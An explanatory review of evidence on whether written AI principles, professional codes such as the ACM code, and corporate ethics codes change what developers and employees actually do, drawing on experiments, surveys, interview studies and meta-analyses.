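# Do Written AI Principles Change What Developers Do?

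## What written AI principles are and how they could change a decision

Written AI principles are published statements in which AI developers, or their professions, say how they will act. Some list broad values such as fairness and transparency. Others set specific limits, for example on what a company will sell to the police, or on how dangerous a model may become before the company stops work on it. Most were published after 2016.

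Lawyers class these documents as soft law, meaning norms that create expectations but that no court or regulator enforces directly. Soft law has advantages for a fast-moving technology because any organisation can write it, revise it when circumstances change and apply it across borders. However, a company can ignore it. Researchers, campaigners and the companies themselves disagree about whether such documents change what developers build, release, sell or stop.

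### Kinds of document

People call at least six kinds of document "AI principles," and these differ in who makes the promise and who is supposed to keep it.

- A professional code tells the members of an occupation how to behave, whoever employs them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, has a code that tells members to avoid harm.
- A corporate code is a company's rulebook for its own staff. Most such codes deal with matters like bribery and conflicts of interest. Deutsche Telekom's AI guidelines extend the idea to the way employees handle AI.
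- AI principles in the narrow sense are a list of values for the technology. Google has had such a list since 2018.
- A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes publicly, often to a government, without any legal duty to make it. In 2023 several leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their systems for security before releasing them.
- A safety framework names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards or pauses that each will trigger. The level of ability at which a response falls due is a capability threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are both of this kind.
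- A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model, such as write malware.

The kinds of principles also differ in how easily an outsider could catch someone breaking them. A company that promises to run a particular test before release has clearly broken its promise if it skips the test, but one that promises to respect human dignity can argue that almost anything it does is consistent with that.

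### How many there are, and how few mention enforcement

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected every set of ethical principles or guidelines for AI they could find, 84 in total. Private companies had issued 19, government agencies 18, and professional and scientific societies only seven. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced more than a third.

Of the 84 documents, 73 include transparency, 68 justice and fairness, 60 avoiding harm, 60 responsibility, and 47 privacy. No principle appears in all of them. Even when documents share a principle, they can differ on what it requires: Jobin and colleagues found that those calling for transparency asked developers to disclose quite different things, including source code, the use of data, the limits of a system and investments in AI. Only 24 of the documents addressed the issuer's own members, employees or similar insiders.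 Much of this literature is advice to other people, which matters when asking whether issuers changed their own conduct.

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, of Arizona State University, made a broader count in *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by the Brookings Institution. They found 634 soft-law programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 onwards. The total is much higher because it includes standards, certification schemes and, above all, 344 sets of recommendations or strategies. *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the same survey on the OECD's AI policy site, lists 158 sets of principles, 23 professional guidelines or codes of conduct, and 12 voluntary bans or moratoriums.

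About 30% of the 634 programmes that Gutierrez and Marchant surveyed publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That figure is generous, because they count a staff training course or an internal committee as a mechanism, as well as checks by an independent third party. The true share would be higher if some organisations have procedures they don't publicise, but outsiders can't rely on unannounced procedures. The survey stops at the end of 2019, before the first safety frameworks, so it doesn't show how newer documents perform.

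### How a text could act on a decision

Written principles can change a decision most directly when management adopts them as a rule and employees follow it like any other rule at work. *Soft law 2.0* lists what this requires: training, written procedures, indicators, a budget, a responsible unit and senior managers committed to the programme. The rule must also be precise enough to follow. Suppose a model imperfectly predicts a trait that is more common in one group than in another. Two sensible measures of fairness then conflict, because if a score means the same thing in both groups, the error rates will differ between them. An engineer told only to be fair still has to choose between the measures. The engineer can act on an instruction that names a measure, or that names the person who picks one and requires a published reason.

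A text may also change behaviour without any penalty, by showing people what others expect or approve. Legal scholars developed this idea, the expressive effect, for statutes long before anyone applied it to AI. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, distinguished using law to make statements from using it to control behaviour directly, and argued that the statements make most sense as attempts to change social norms. In a lecture included in the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, law professor Richard McAdams describes two ways this can happen. First, a law can give people information. A new smoking ban may reveal that legislators think second-hand smoke is harmful, or that disapproval of smoking is growing, and smokers and non-smokers adjust accordingly. Second, a law can help people coordinate. Drivers obey a one-way sign even when no police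 are around, because each knows that the others have seen it too.

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested the coordination idea in a setting where people's interests conflict. Two players each choose whether to insist on getting their way or to defer. If both defer, each gets 1. If one insists and the other defers, the insister gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If both insist, each loses 1. Deferring is the better bet when the chance that the other player will insist is above one half, so anything that changes a player's guess about the other can change the choice. The experimenters introduced messages that pointed to one of the two stable outcomes (one player insists, the other defers) without changing the payoffs. Players moved towards the outcome in the message, even when they could see that a random mechanical process had picked it.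 A human messenger had a significantly stronger effect than the random device only when the experimenters chose that person on merit.

That is decent evidence that words without sanctions can matter, but only under narrow conditions. McAdams concedes that someone who is happy to have a shouting match has the same best strategy whatever the other person does, so only sanctions or a belief in the law's legitimacy would change their behavior. The same limit applies to AI companies. If two developers are deciding whether to delay a release for further testing, and each would wait provided the other did, a pair of public pledges might be enough to make both wait. But pledges don't remove the incentive to release first if each developer gains by doing so whatever its rival does. Both situations probably occur in the industry, for different decisions.

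Company principles are also at a disadvantage compared with law. McAdams and Nadler accept that statements other than laws can create the same effect, but note that law usually gets more publicity and is seen as more legitimate. Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, adds that people generally respond to law through the groups they are committed to, rather than as isolated individuals. If the same holds for company documents, an engineer's reaction will depend a good deal on whether close colleagues take the principles seriously.

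Companies also make promises to persuade outsiders that they are careful. This signalling works when making the promise is worthwhile for careful firms but too costly for careless ones. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to any firm, and signing a pledge costs a careful firm 4 because it already does most of what the pledge requires. Signing would cost a careless firm 15, because it would have to build a testing programme from nothing or face exposure. The careful firm gains 6 by signing, while the careless firm would lose 5 and so doesn't sign. Outsiders can then tell the two apart by who signed.

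Now suppose nobody can check whether a firm keeps its pledge. The careless firm signs, changes nothing, and pays 1 for the press release. Both firms sign, so outsiders learn nothing from the pledge. If they know that half of all firms are careful, they might value a signatory at 5 instead of 10. The careful firm still signs, because refusing would make it look careless, but its net gain falls from 6 to 1, while the careless firm gains 4. This is close to what game theorists call cheap talk, which McAdams and Nadler define as communication that is costless, non-binding and impossible to verify.

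Even with good checking, a signature can stop separating the firms if the benefit of being believed grows. If being believed were worth 20, the careless firm would gain 5 by signing at a cost of 15, so it would sign too. When only the careful firm signs, outsiders learn from the pledge which firm to trust, but the pledge may have changed very little about what either firm does, since the careful firm was already doing most of the work.

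The liability effect arises when somebody can use a published promise against its author in court or before a regulator. California's AI safety law and the lawsuit against OpenAI have made this a real possibility. Principles can also gain legal force indirectly. Marchant, in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), notes that once principles are well established in an industry, courts may hold a company that ignores them liable for the resulting damage, and insurers may refuse to cover the company. A firm that fears this may keep its promises. It may also promise less or use vaguer words, as lawyers will often recommend.

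Other outsiders can also attach consequences. The leading journals in stem cell research require authors to show that they followed agreed standards, which Marchant regards as a powerful incentive. Video game publishers created an age-rating system to avoid government regulation, according to *Soft law 2.0*. In both examples the text mattered because it said what people had to do, but the pressure to comply came from the journals and the threat of legislation.

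### Ethics washing and decoupling

Critics say that companies publish principles to win trust or avoid regulation and then carry on as before, a practice they call ethics washing. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, complained that ethics had become the easy alternative to government rules, and that a framework meant to go beyond the law could serve as an excuse to ignore it. Wagner's example is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people was shared without a legal basis.

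Wagner proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously. The organisation should involve outsiders early and regularly, submit to independent oversight, and be open about how and why it makes decisions. It should keep to a stable list of standards and explain why it chose them. It should not substitute ethics for people's rights, and it should say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Judging by Gutierrez and Marchant's figures, most AI soft law would fail the oversight condition, at least as far as one can tell from public information.

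Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, attributed the weakness of AI principles to the conditions in which they are applied. Medicine also relies on broad principles, but it has four things that AI development lacked: a shared aim and a fiduciary duty to patients (a legal obligation to act in their interest), a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that can punish doctors. On this view, copying medicine's principles without its institutions copies the part that has the least effect. The comparison suggests that the same words could have quite different effects in different organisations, so a document should not be judged by its wording alone.

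In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can interpret a word like "sustainability" to fit whatever it has already decided to do. Even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. They are isolated because universities and employers give ethics little attention, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. Munn also cites interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies developing AI. All the participants agreed that ethics was important, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. Five companies are too few to represent an industry, and the interviews predate the recent safety frameworks.

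An organisation's formal policy can differ from its daily work for a long time without anyone being dishonest. Sociologists call this decoupling, and the standard explanation comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). In this account, organisations need legitimacy as well as efficiency, and they gain legitimacy by adopting the offices, programmes and policies that society regards as proper. But general rules often fit badly with specific work. Following them to the letter would be expensive, and close inspection would only expose the mismatch. So organisations keep the policy but loosen its connection to the work. They make goals vague, delegate to professionals, and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, in the paper's example, concentrate on treating patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. An AI company might similarly report how many employees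 had taken its ethics course but keep no record of the products it changed as a result.

The staff in such an organisation may be sincere. Meyer and Rowan thought public displays of commitment could lead people to work harder behind the scenes to make things go right. That makes decoupling harder to detect than plain ethics washing, because interviews with well-meaning employees will not reveal it. It is better to check whether anyone inspects the work and whether the findings ever change a plan.

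Defenders of written principles can reasonably reply that vagueness is a fault of particular documents, which can be fixed by adding requirements that a non-specialist can check. Where values conflict, a guideline can require the developer to choose between them, act on the choice and publish it. Legislators, courts or standards bodies can add enforcement later. Manufacturers in Europe already use the CE mark to certify for themselves that many of their products meet safety rules, and few people conclude from this that the rules are meaningless.

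Written principles also let critics and employees hold a company to its own standard. A critic who can cite them need only show that the company broke its word, which is usually easier than persuading the public that its conduct is wrong. Similarly, an engineer who objects to a contract can ask managers to follow their own published policy, rather than appeal only to conscience as one dissenter among many staff. Such appeals can work even if managers published the policy for cynical reasons. How often they work is a separate question, and they are weak wherever managers can quietly rewrite the policy.

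Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned of an opposite error, in which justified anger at corporate ethics turns into contempt for moral reasoning itself. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, has a related worry that criticizing AI can let the rest of us avoid responsibility for the values these systems embody. Both warnings about the debate are fair, but we have to look at cases to learn whether a given company did anything differently.

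### How to tell whether a text made a difference

Four questions help to separate a document that changed a decision from one that merely accompanied it.

1. What did the text require? The wording in force on the day of the decision is what counts, and it has to be possible to break it. If no conduct would have violated the text, the company's compliance is not informative.
2. What did the organisation do? Contracts, release dates, test results and products withdrawn from sale are better evidence here than the organisation's own account of its values.
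3. What did that cost? A company that gives up a market it had no hope of winning has given up nothing. Lost revenue, a delayed release or a quarrel with a large customer suggests that something was pulling against the company's ordinary interests.
4. What would have happened without the text? This is the counterfactual, and it is much the hardest of the four. A costly decision may still owe nothing to the document if employees were threatening to leave, a scandal was in the newspapers or a law was on its way.

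Researchers can't observe what an organisation would have done without its principles, so they look for substitutes. Comparing organisations that signed a pledge with those that did not can mislead, because the two groups may already have differed. Suppose careful firms test 90% of their products before release and careless firms test 30%, and only the careful firms sign a pledge, which changes neither figure. A later survey will find a gap of 60 percentage points between signatories and the rest, none of it caused by the pledge. As in the successful version of the signalling example, the pledge separates careful firms from careless ones, and the better it does so, the more misleading the comparison becomes.

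Comparing firms that signed a pledge with firms that didn't can also underestimate the pledge's effect. If the pledge changes what customers and engineers across an industry expect, firms that never signed may improve too, which narrows the gap between the two groups.

Measuring both groups before and after the pledge helps. Suppose signatories go from testing 60% of their products to testing 80%, while other firms go from 40% to 55%. The final gap is 25 points, but signatories improved by only 5 points more than the others. The 5-point difference is a better estimate of the pledge's effect, but still not a safe one, because firms that were already planning to improve may be the most willing to sign. Internal records can sometimes provide further evidence, if they show managers weighing the text against a more profitable option. Timing can sometimes help too, if conduct changed soon after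 the text did and nothing else had happened in between.

The cleanest solution is to choose at random who receives the text, so that those who get it and those who don't are otherwise alike on average. Researchers can hardly assign safety policies to large companies this way, but they can do so with a code of ethics for individual software developers.

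## The ACM code of ethics tested on software developers

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran an experiment with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which had just updated it for the first time since 1992. The ACM intends the code to be a basis for ethical decisions, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had checked whether it worked as one.

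### How the experiment worked

The researchers had hoped to ask people about ethical decisions they had faced at work, but pilot interviews suggested that participants might not remember any or might not want to discuss them. So they turned 82 posts about ethical problems from a question-and-answer site for programmers into short scenarios, or vignettes. They added others from a 1998 study of business students by Cleek and Leonard, whose method they were copying. The final set had 11 vignettes, seven based on the posts and four on the older study. Because people don't need a code to answer easy questions, the researchers preferred vignettes on which a trial group had disagreed, apart from two that resembled well-known scandals.

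The participants were 63 students on a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random (29 students and 49 professionals), learned that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) learned only that the backbone was strong ethical standards. Everyone then read the vignettes in random order and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

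One vignette resembled the dispute between Uber and the self-driving car company Waymo, which began when a Waymo engineer took code home and then left for Uber. The developer in the vignette could either download data to a personal hard drive and work at home or stay late at the office. Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars met legal pollution limits only when their software detected an inspection. In this one, participants had to say whether they would write software to evade a test.

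| Choice | Students with the code | Students, control | Professionals with the code | Professionals, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the data home | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 |
| Write the test-evading software | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |

The researchers compared the groups using the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers to a vignette and checks whether one group's ranks tend to be higher than the other's. They ran it once per vignette. With 11 independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 43% chance that at least one will look significant even if the groups don't differ. They used the standard Benjamini-Hochberg correction to account for this.

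No vignette showed a significant difference, for students or for professionals. The researchers tracked whether students opened the full code or stayed on the background page for at least 30 seconds. The results were the same without the two who did neither. The researchers did not track this for professionals, some of whom may only have skimmed the text.

One unplanned comparison did show a difference. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases may work better than giving them a code. It might, but the study did not randomly assign which students knew the story, and those who follow engineering scandals in the news may already be more careful.

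### What the result can and can't rule out

The experiment did not find that the code affected developers' decisions, but this does not show that the code has no effect. The headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, is therefore stronger than the data support. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also cites the experiment in arguing that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions.

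With groups of only 49 and 56 professionals, a test like this will usually detect a difference of 25 percentage points or more but often miss one of 10. The professionals' answers about the test-evading software are compatible with anything from the code cutting the share willing to write it by about 13 points to the code raising it by about 24. The widest gap in the experiment was among the professionals, on a vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 50% of the control group. That would be a large effect for a few pages of text, but chance could easily produce one such gap among the experiment's 22 comparisons (11 vignettes for each of two kinds of participant).

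Participants in the control group had just read that their new employer cared about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the ACM's wording adds to such a general statement. It provides little evidence about the difference between a company that talks about ethics and one that never does.

The choices were also hypothetical. Respondents could choose to stay late at the office without having to do it, and no manager was waiting for the result. This could hide an effect of the ACM code if nearly everyone gives the proper answer anyway, as they did on taking data home. It can't explain the lack of an effect on the question about test-evading software, where 40% of the professionals chose the bad option and the ACM code could have improved many answers.

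Finally, participants read the code once, shortly before answering, and nobody would enforce it. The experiment didn't test the effect of years of training, or of an employer that disciplined people under the code. Nobody seems to have repeated it with the same vignettes, so these limits remain.

### Moral reminders

A well-known experiment gave reason to expect the code to work. Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, gave students 20 number puzzles and offered money for correct answers. Some students could cheat because they reported their own scores. Beforehand, some had tried to write down the Ten Commandments, while others had listed ten books they read in high school. Among those able to cheat, the Commandments group reported solving about 1.5 fewer puzzles. The researchers proposed that most people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of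 themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder lowers that limit. If so, a code of ethics could work simply because someone sees it at the right moment.

The Ten Commandments result did not replicate. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) coordinated 25 laboratories that repeated the experiment under a plan fixed in advance. In the main analysis of 4,674 people from 19 of the laboratories, participants who could cheat reported solving 0.11 *more* puzzles after recalling the Commandments. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out an effect close to the original.

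In a related study of honesty pledges, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more honest on forms when they signed a declaration at the top instead of at the bottom. In their largest study, customers of a car insurer who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed last, even though higher mileage would raise their premiums. In 2020 the same researchers, with two new colleagues, published several failed attempts to reproduce the effect. In 2021 the statistics blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper.

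Given the evidence above, the ACM result is roughly what one should expect. The puzzle experiments are only loosely comparable to a developer's work, though. Their participants were tempted to take a few dollars when nobody was looking, but in many of a developer's dilemmas, the developer may gain nothing personally from the bad option or may not know which option is bad.

### Experiments on people building systems

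In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) avoided relying on hypothetical choices by giving about 400 machine-learning engineers a real task. Most were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and another 60 were freelancers. Each wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths test scores from the biographical details in a job application, then used it to predict scores for 20,000 new people.

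The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received good training data. The other three received data with a realistic flaw, an unrepresentative sample of people. Of these three, one got nothing else, one got a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder plus a jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their random scatter. It did much less to reduce bias, the systematic error it had warned about. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice and ended up with worse algorithms than people who had received only the reminder. Biased data caused most of the bias, and a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. This result is more encouraging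 than the ACM one because a few words improved real work. But the biggest improvement came from better data, which an individual engineer often can't order because somebody has to pay for it.

In *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability*, Ayoola, Kuutila and colleagues (2024) tested two design aids on 79 computer science undergraduates. The students prioritized 27 possible features of a face recognition system in a shopping mall. Six people had earlier agreed that nine of the features would benefit social justice, nine would harm it and nine were neutral. Some students received personas, which are invented users with names, backgrounds and frustrations. Others received a map of everyone the system might affect, both aids or neither.

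Students with personas gave the harmful features significantly lower priority but did not rate the beneficial ones higher. The map had no significant effect. From this and the Volkswagen finding, I think it is reasonable to guess that particular people and events influence developers more than general statements do. It is still a guess, because the experiment had fewer students than the 104 its designers had aimed for, and it told them to consider the materials, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

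### What practitioners say gets in the way

Surveys and interviews can't isolate the effect of a document. They can show what else bears on a decision, which the vignettes left out.

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020), in *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, surveyed 249 people at 211 software companies, 106 of which developed AI. Most of the companies were Finnish or American. When asked who would be liable for harm, 39% of respondents skipped the question or said they didn't know. About half of the companies had a fallback plan for when a system behaved unexpectedly, and 51% thought that nobody could misuse their system. The researchers concluded that AI ethics guidelines had had no notable effect on practice. They based this largely on the finding that companies that developed AI answered much like those that did not. This evidence is indirect,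 and it dates from a time when many of the guidelines were only a year or two old.

Three interview studies go further into the reasons.

- Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, all of whom worked on making AI fairer or more accountable. Eleven of them did so as volunteers, outside their official jobs.
- Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, collected 115 survey responses from software engineers in mid-2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents.
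- Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people focused on responsible AI, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies.

All three samples over-represent people who already care about ethics, and ethics staff have a reason to blame management when their advice isn't followed. The studies can't show how common any problem is, and they describe the industry before the first safety frameworks came out in 2023. Still, the accounts are strikingly similar, and hardly anyone complains of not knowing what was right.

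Deadlines come up constantly. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams were friendly and wanted to help, but had to launch their products. Teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained a model, when a serious objection would cause a delay. Reviews at the design stage went better. One former engineer said that no vice-president would let the ethics team hold up somebody else's product. A director outside the ethics team had never consulted the fairness team and saw no need to, even though the director's company had faced repeated criticism for racial bias in its algorithms.

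Companies also reward work whose effects they can measure. An intern at a business that depended on user engagement had to find proof that slowing the platform down would cost less than the harm it prevented, and never saw any. Most people Rakova and colleagues interviewed struggled to show the effect of their work in figures their employers used, such as clicks or revenue, so the work counted for little in performance reviews. Bad publicity did get attention, and some interviewees would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

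General principles also fail to give engineers the numbers they want. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Doteveryone (2019), a British think tank, reported that technology workers wanted practical guidelines. It advised companies to stop drafting voluntary codes and improve their practice instead.

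Of these obstacles, developers' lack of authority is the hardest to fix by writing a better code. One engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues objected to rounding map coordinates in a way that would wrongly deny some people insurance, and proposed flagging the borderline cases for a further check. The client wasn't interested and the manager threatened dismissal, so the engineer quit. The same engineer had once found a fault in software for simulating construction cranes, and that company investigated immediately because a series of accidents had made everyone nervous. The outcome depended on what the employer wanted. Engineers with savings also found it easier to refuse, while those whose visas depended on their jobs had little freedom to do so.

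Frequent reorganisation weakens even people who have some influence. The intern at the engagement business had three bosses in three months. Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams in 2023 and said it had moved staff into product groups, according to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024). People inside product teams see problems earlier, but they also report to the managers whose launches they may need to delay.

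Widder and colleagues describe two cases in which a written text played a direct part. One interviewee, worried that a job-matching service was not vetting employers properly, quoted the organisation's own code of ethics to senior managers. The interviewee also said that a director had answered an ethical concern by saying that the aid sector is small and that a career in it was now more or less over. In the other case, a survey respondent's company had a policy that nobody had to work on software projects for military use, which made it easy to ask for different work. The policy gave employees a definite right against their employer, which the ACM has no power to grant.

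### Newer surveys

More recent surveys have found similar results. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024, and 78% agreed that technology products can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties. Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. IT Brew also quoted a founder who thought fear of not finding another job was making developers less willing to object.

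Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners, about a third of them living in Africa, and concluded that practitioners often lacked the support to deal with ethical problems. Women, disabled people and members of ethnic minorities reported more concerns than others and felt more able to act on them. This seems to conflict with the interviews by Ali and colleagues, in which staff from marginalised backgrounds described running the greatest personal risk when they spoke up. Both could be true if the people most willing to object also suffer the most for it.

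Developers tend to attribute product decisions to their company's leaders. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, 81% said that the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced product design a great deal or a fair amount. A professional code is written for developers, who may agree with all of it and still have no say over when a product launches. An employer's code comes from the people who set the launch date, and they can discipline or dismiss staff who ignore it.

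## Corporate codes of ethics and employee conduct

Researchers have studied corporate codes of ethics for much longer than they have studied AI principles. Since the 1970s, they have examined whether these codes reduce misconduct such as bribery, false accounting and discrimination.

### Why most large firms have a code

Nearly all large companies have a code of ethics. *An Updated Inquiry into the Study of Corporate Codes of Ethics* (Babri, Davidson and Helin, 2019) cites a 2013 finding that 95% of the companies in the Fortune US 100 and the Fortune Global 100 had one. Companies adopt codes to guide employees, protect the company's reputation and meet stock exchange rules, and sometimes because other companies have them.

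American criminal law also gives companies a financial reason to have an ethics programme. Under federal guidelines for sentencing organisations, introduced in 1991, a judge multiplies a base fine, which reflects the seriousness of the offence, by a range that depends on a "culpability score." The score starts at five and rises if, for example, senior managers took part. An effective compliance and ethics programme lowers it by three points (Law Journal Newsletters, 2005). Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2023), a score of five means a fine of one to two times the base, and a score of two means 0.4 to 0.8 times. With a base fine of $10 million, the programme would reduce the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

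To earn the reduction, a company must have not only a code but also board oversight, training, monitoring, a way for staff to report problems without fear, and discipline for offenders. The Commission tightened these requirements in 2004, after a series of accounting scandals had led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Courts rarely grant the reduction. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since fiscal year 1992 received credit for an effective programme. Almost 90% had no programme. The Commission suggests that lacking one may contribute to prosecution. That is possible, but the figures exclude companies that were never prosecuted, so they can't show how well programmes prevent crime. Companies with good programmes may also avoid being sentenced because US prosecutors consider compliance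 when deciding whether to charge them.

### Why the studies disagree

*The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 empirical studies. About 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive. The count involves some judgment, since a 1987 study by Mathews appears in three of these five categories.

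Researchers disagree partly because they use the word "code" for different things. Some mean a statement of values, and others mean a list of specific rules. They also test codes against different goals, including less fraud, less child labour, a better reputation and more social diversity. A code might achieve one goal and not another. The study of social diversity didn't check whether the companies' codes mentioned diversity.

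Results also depend on whom researchers ask. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people how they perceived what happened in practice. This tends to produce favourable results, especially when respondents are asked whether their own code works. In a 1980 survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their company's code. Another researcher asked one person at each of 650 companies whether the code helped to ensure sound conduct, and the answers were positive. Studies of students give less favourable results, but in many of them, as in the ACM experiment, participants made decisions immediately after reading a code.

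Only four of the studies used more or less objective data. Mathews compared the codes of 485 American manufacturers with the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980, and found a slight effect that was not statistically significant. But a company may write a code because it is in legal trouble, which would make codes look useless or even harmful in such a comparison. Regulators might also find it easier to pursue a company that has put its obligations in writing.

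A before-and-after study avoids some of these problems. At Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands, damage to company vehicles fell by 25% in the six months after the airport introduced a code. The result is unusually concrete, but the study had no similar airport without a new code for comparison, and six months is a short time. Kaptein, who co-wrote both this study and the review, was a director at a KPMG unit where he had helped more than 40 companies develop codes.

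### Having a code and enforcing it

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined 136 samples from over 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. After accounting for other features of the workplace, it found no detectable effect from merely having a code. However, people made fewer unethical choices where the employer enforced its code.

An apparent benefit of codes can vanish when the analysis accounts for whether firms punish misconduct. Suppose that 10% of employees see misconduct at any firm that punishes it, and 30% at any firm that doesn't, whether or not the firm has a code. Firms with codes are more likely to punish misconduct, so a smaller share of their employees would see it overall. But among firms that punish misconduct, the share would be the same with or without a code, and likewise among firms that don't.

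| | Firms with a code | Firms without a code |
|---|---|---|
| Punish misconduct | 60 firms, 10% see misconduct | 20 firms, 10% see misconduct |
| Don't punish it | 40 firms, 30% see misconduct | 80 firms, 30% see misconduct |
| Average | 18% | 26% |

A researcher who looks only at the averages will find 8 percentage points less misconduct at firms with codes, but one who compares firms that punish misconduct only with each other will find no difference. A firm's ethical climate, meaning its employees' shared sense of what conduct is acceptable, can mislead researchers in the same way. If firms with a good climate are more likely to write codes, the codes will seem to produce good behaviour that would have occurred anyway.

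This doesn't prove that codes are useless. In the example, careful managers may both write codes and punish misconduct, in which case the code itself does nothing. But suppose adopting a code raises the number of firms that punish misconduct from 20 to 60, perhaps because it is awkward to discipline somebody for breaking an unwritten rule. Then the code reduces misconduct by 8 points, and holding enforcement constant hides the whole effect. The table would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart researchers would need to follow firms before and after they adopt a code, which few have done.

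The evidence on enforcement is also more limited than is often assumed. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study of conscientiousness and code enforcement, notes that the meta-analytic finding rests on a small number of studies. It also reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement, though they are presumably not the employees who most need it.

### What makes a code more likely to work

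Babri and colleagues reviewed 100 papers published between mid-2005 and mid-2016, of which 36 examined the effects of codes. Most of these found somewhat positive effects, a more favorable result than in Kaptein and Schwartz's review. However, most of the evidence came from surveys of perceptions, and the benefits often depended on what else the company did.

Of the factors that might make a code effective, the conduct of managers has the best support. Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, used a survey of 3,075 people at American organisations with at least 200 employees. The amount of unethical behaviour people observed was most strongly related to how far local managers had made the code part of ordinary work, and most weakly related to whether a code existed. All the factors together explained 32% of the variation in observed misconduct, while the code alone explained very little.

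Experiments have found similar results. In a 1982 experiment described by Kaptein and Schwartz, a boss's calculation error made a break-even project look highly profitable, and the boss asked participants to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. Some participants learned that the company's code protected anyone who told the boss's superior the truth, but their decisions differed by only about 3% from those of participants whose code didn't cover the situation. In a later experiment with 80 managers in Germany, reviewed by Babri and colleagues, a supervisor's wish to discriminate in hiring influenced decisions even though it conflicted with the code. Both experiments were simulations, but they let researchers vary what the boss wanted, which surveys can't do.

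Besides the 2010 meta-analysis, the evidence on sanctions includes an exercise with students, in which codes had an effect only when they carried penalties. There are few studies, and the surveys among them are hard to interpret. Employees who rarely see misconduct may assume that their company enforces its code well, even if the real reason is that their colleagues are honest.

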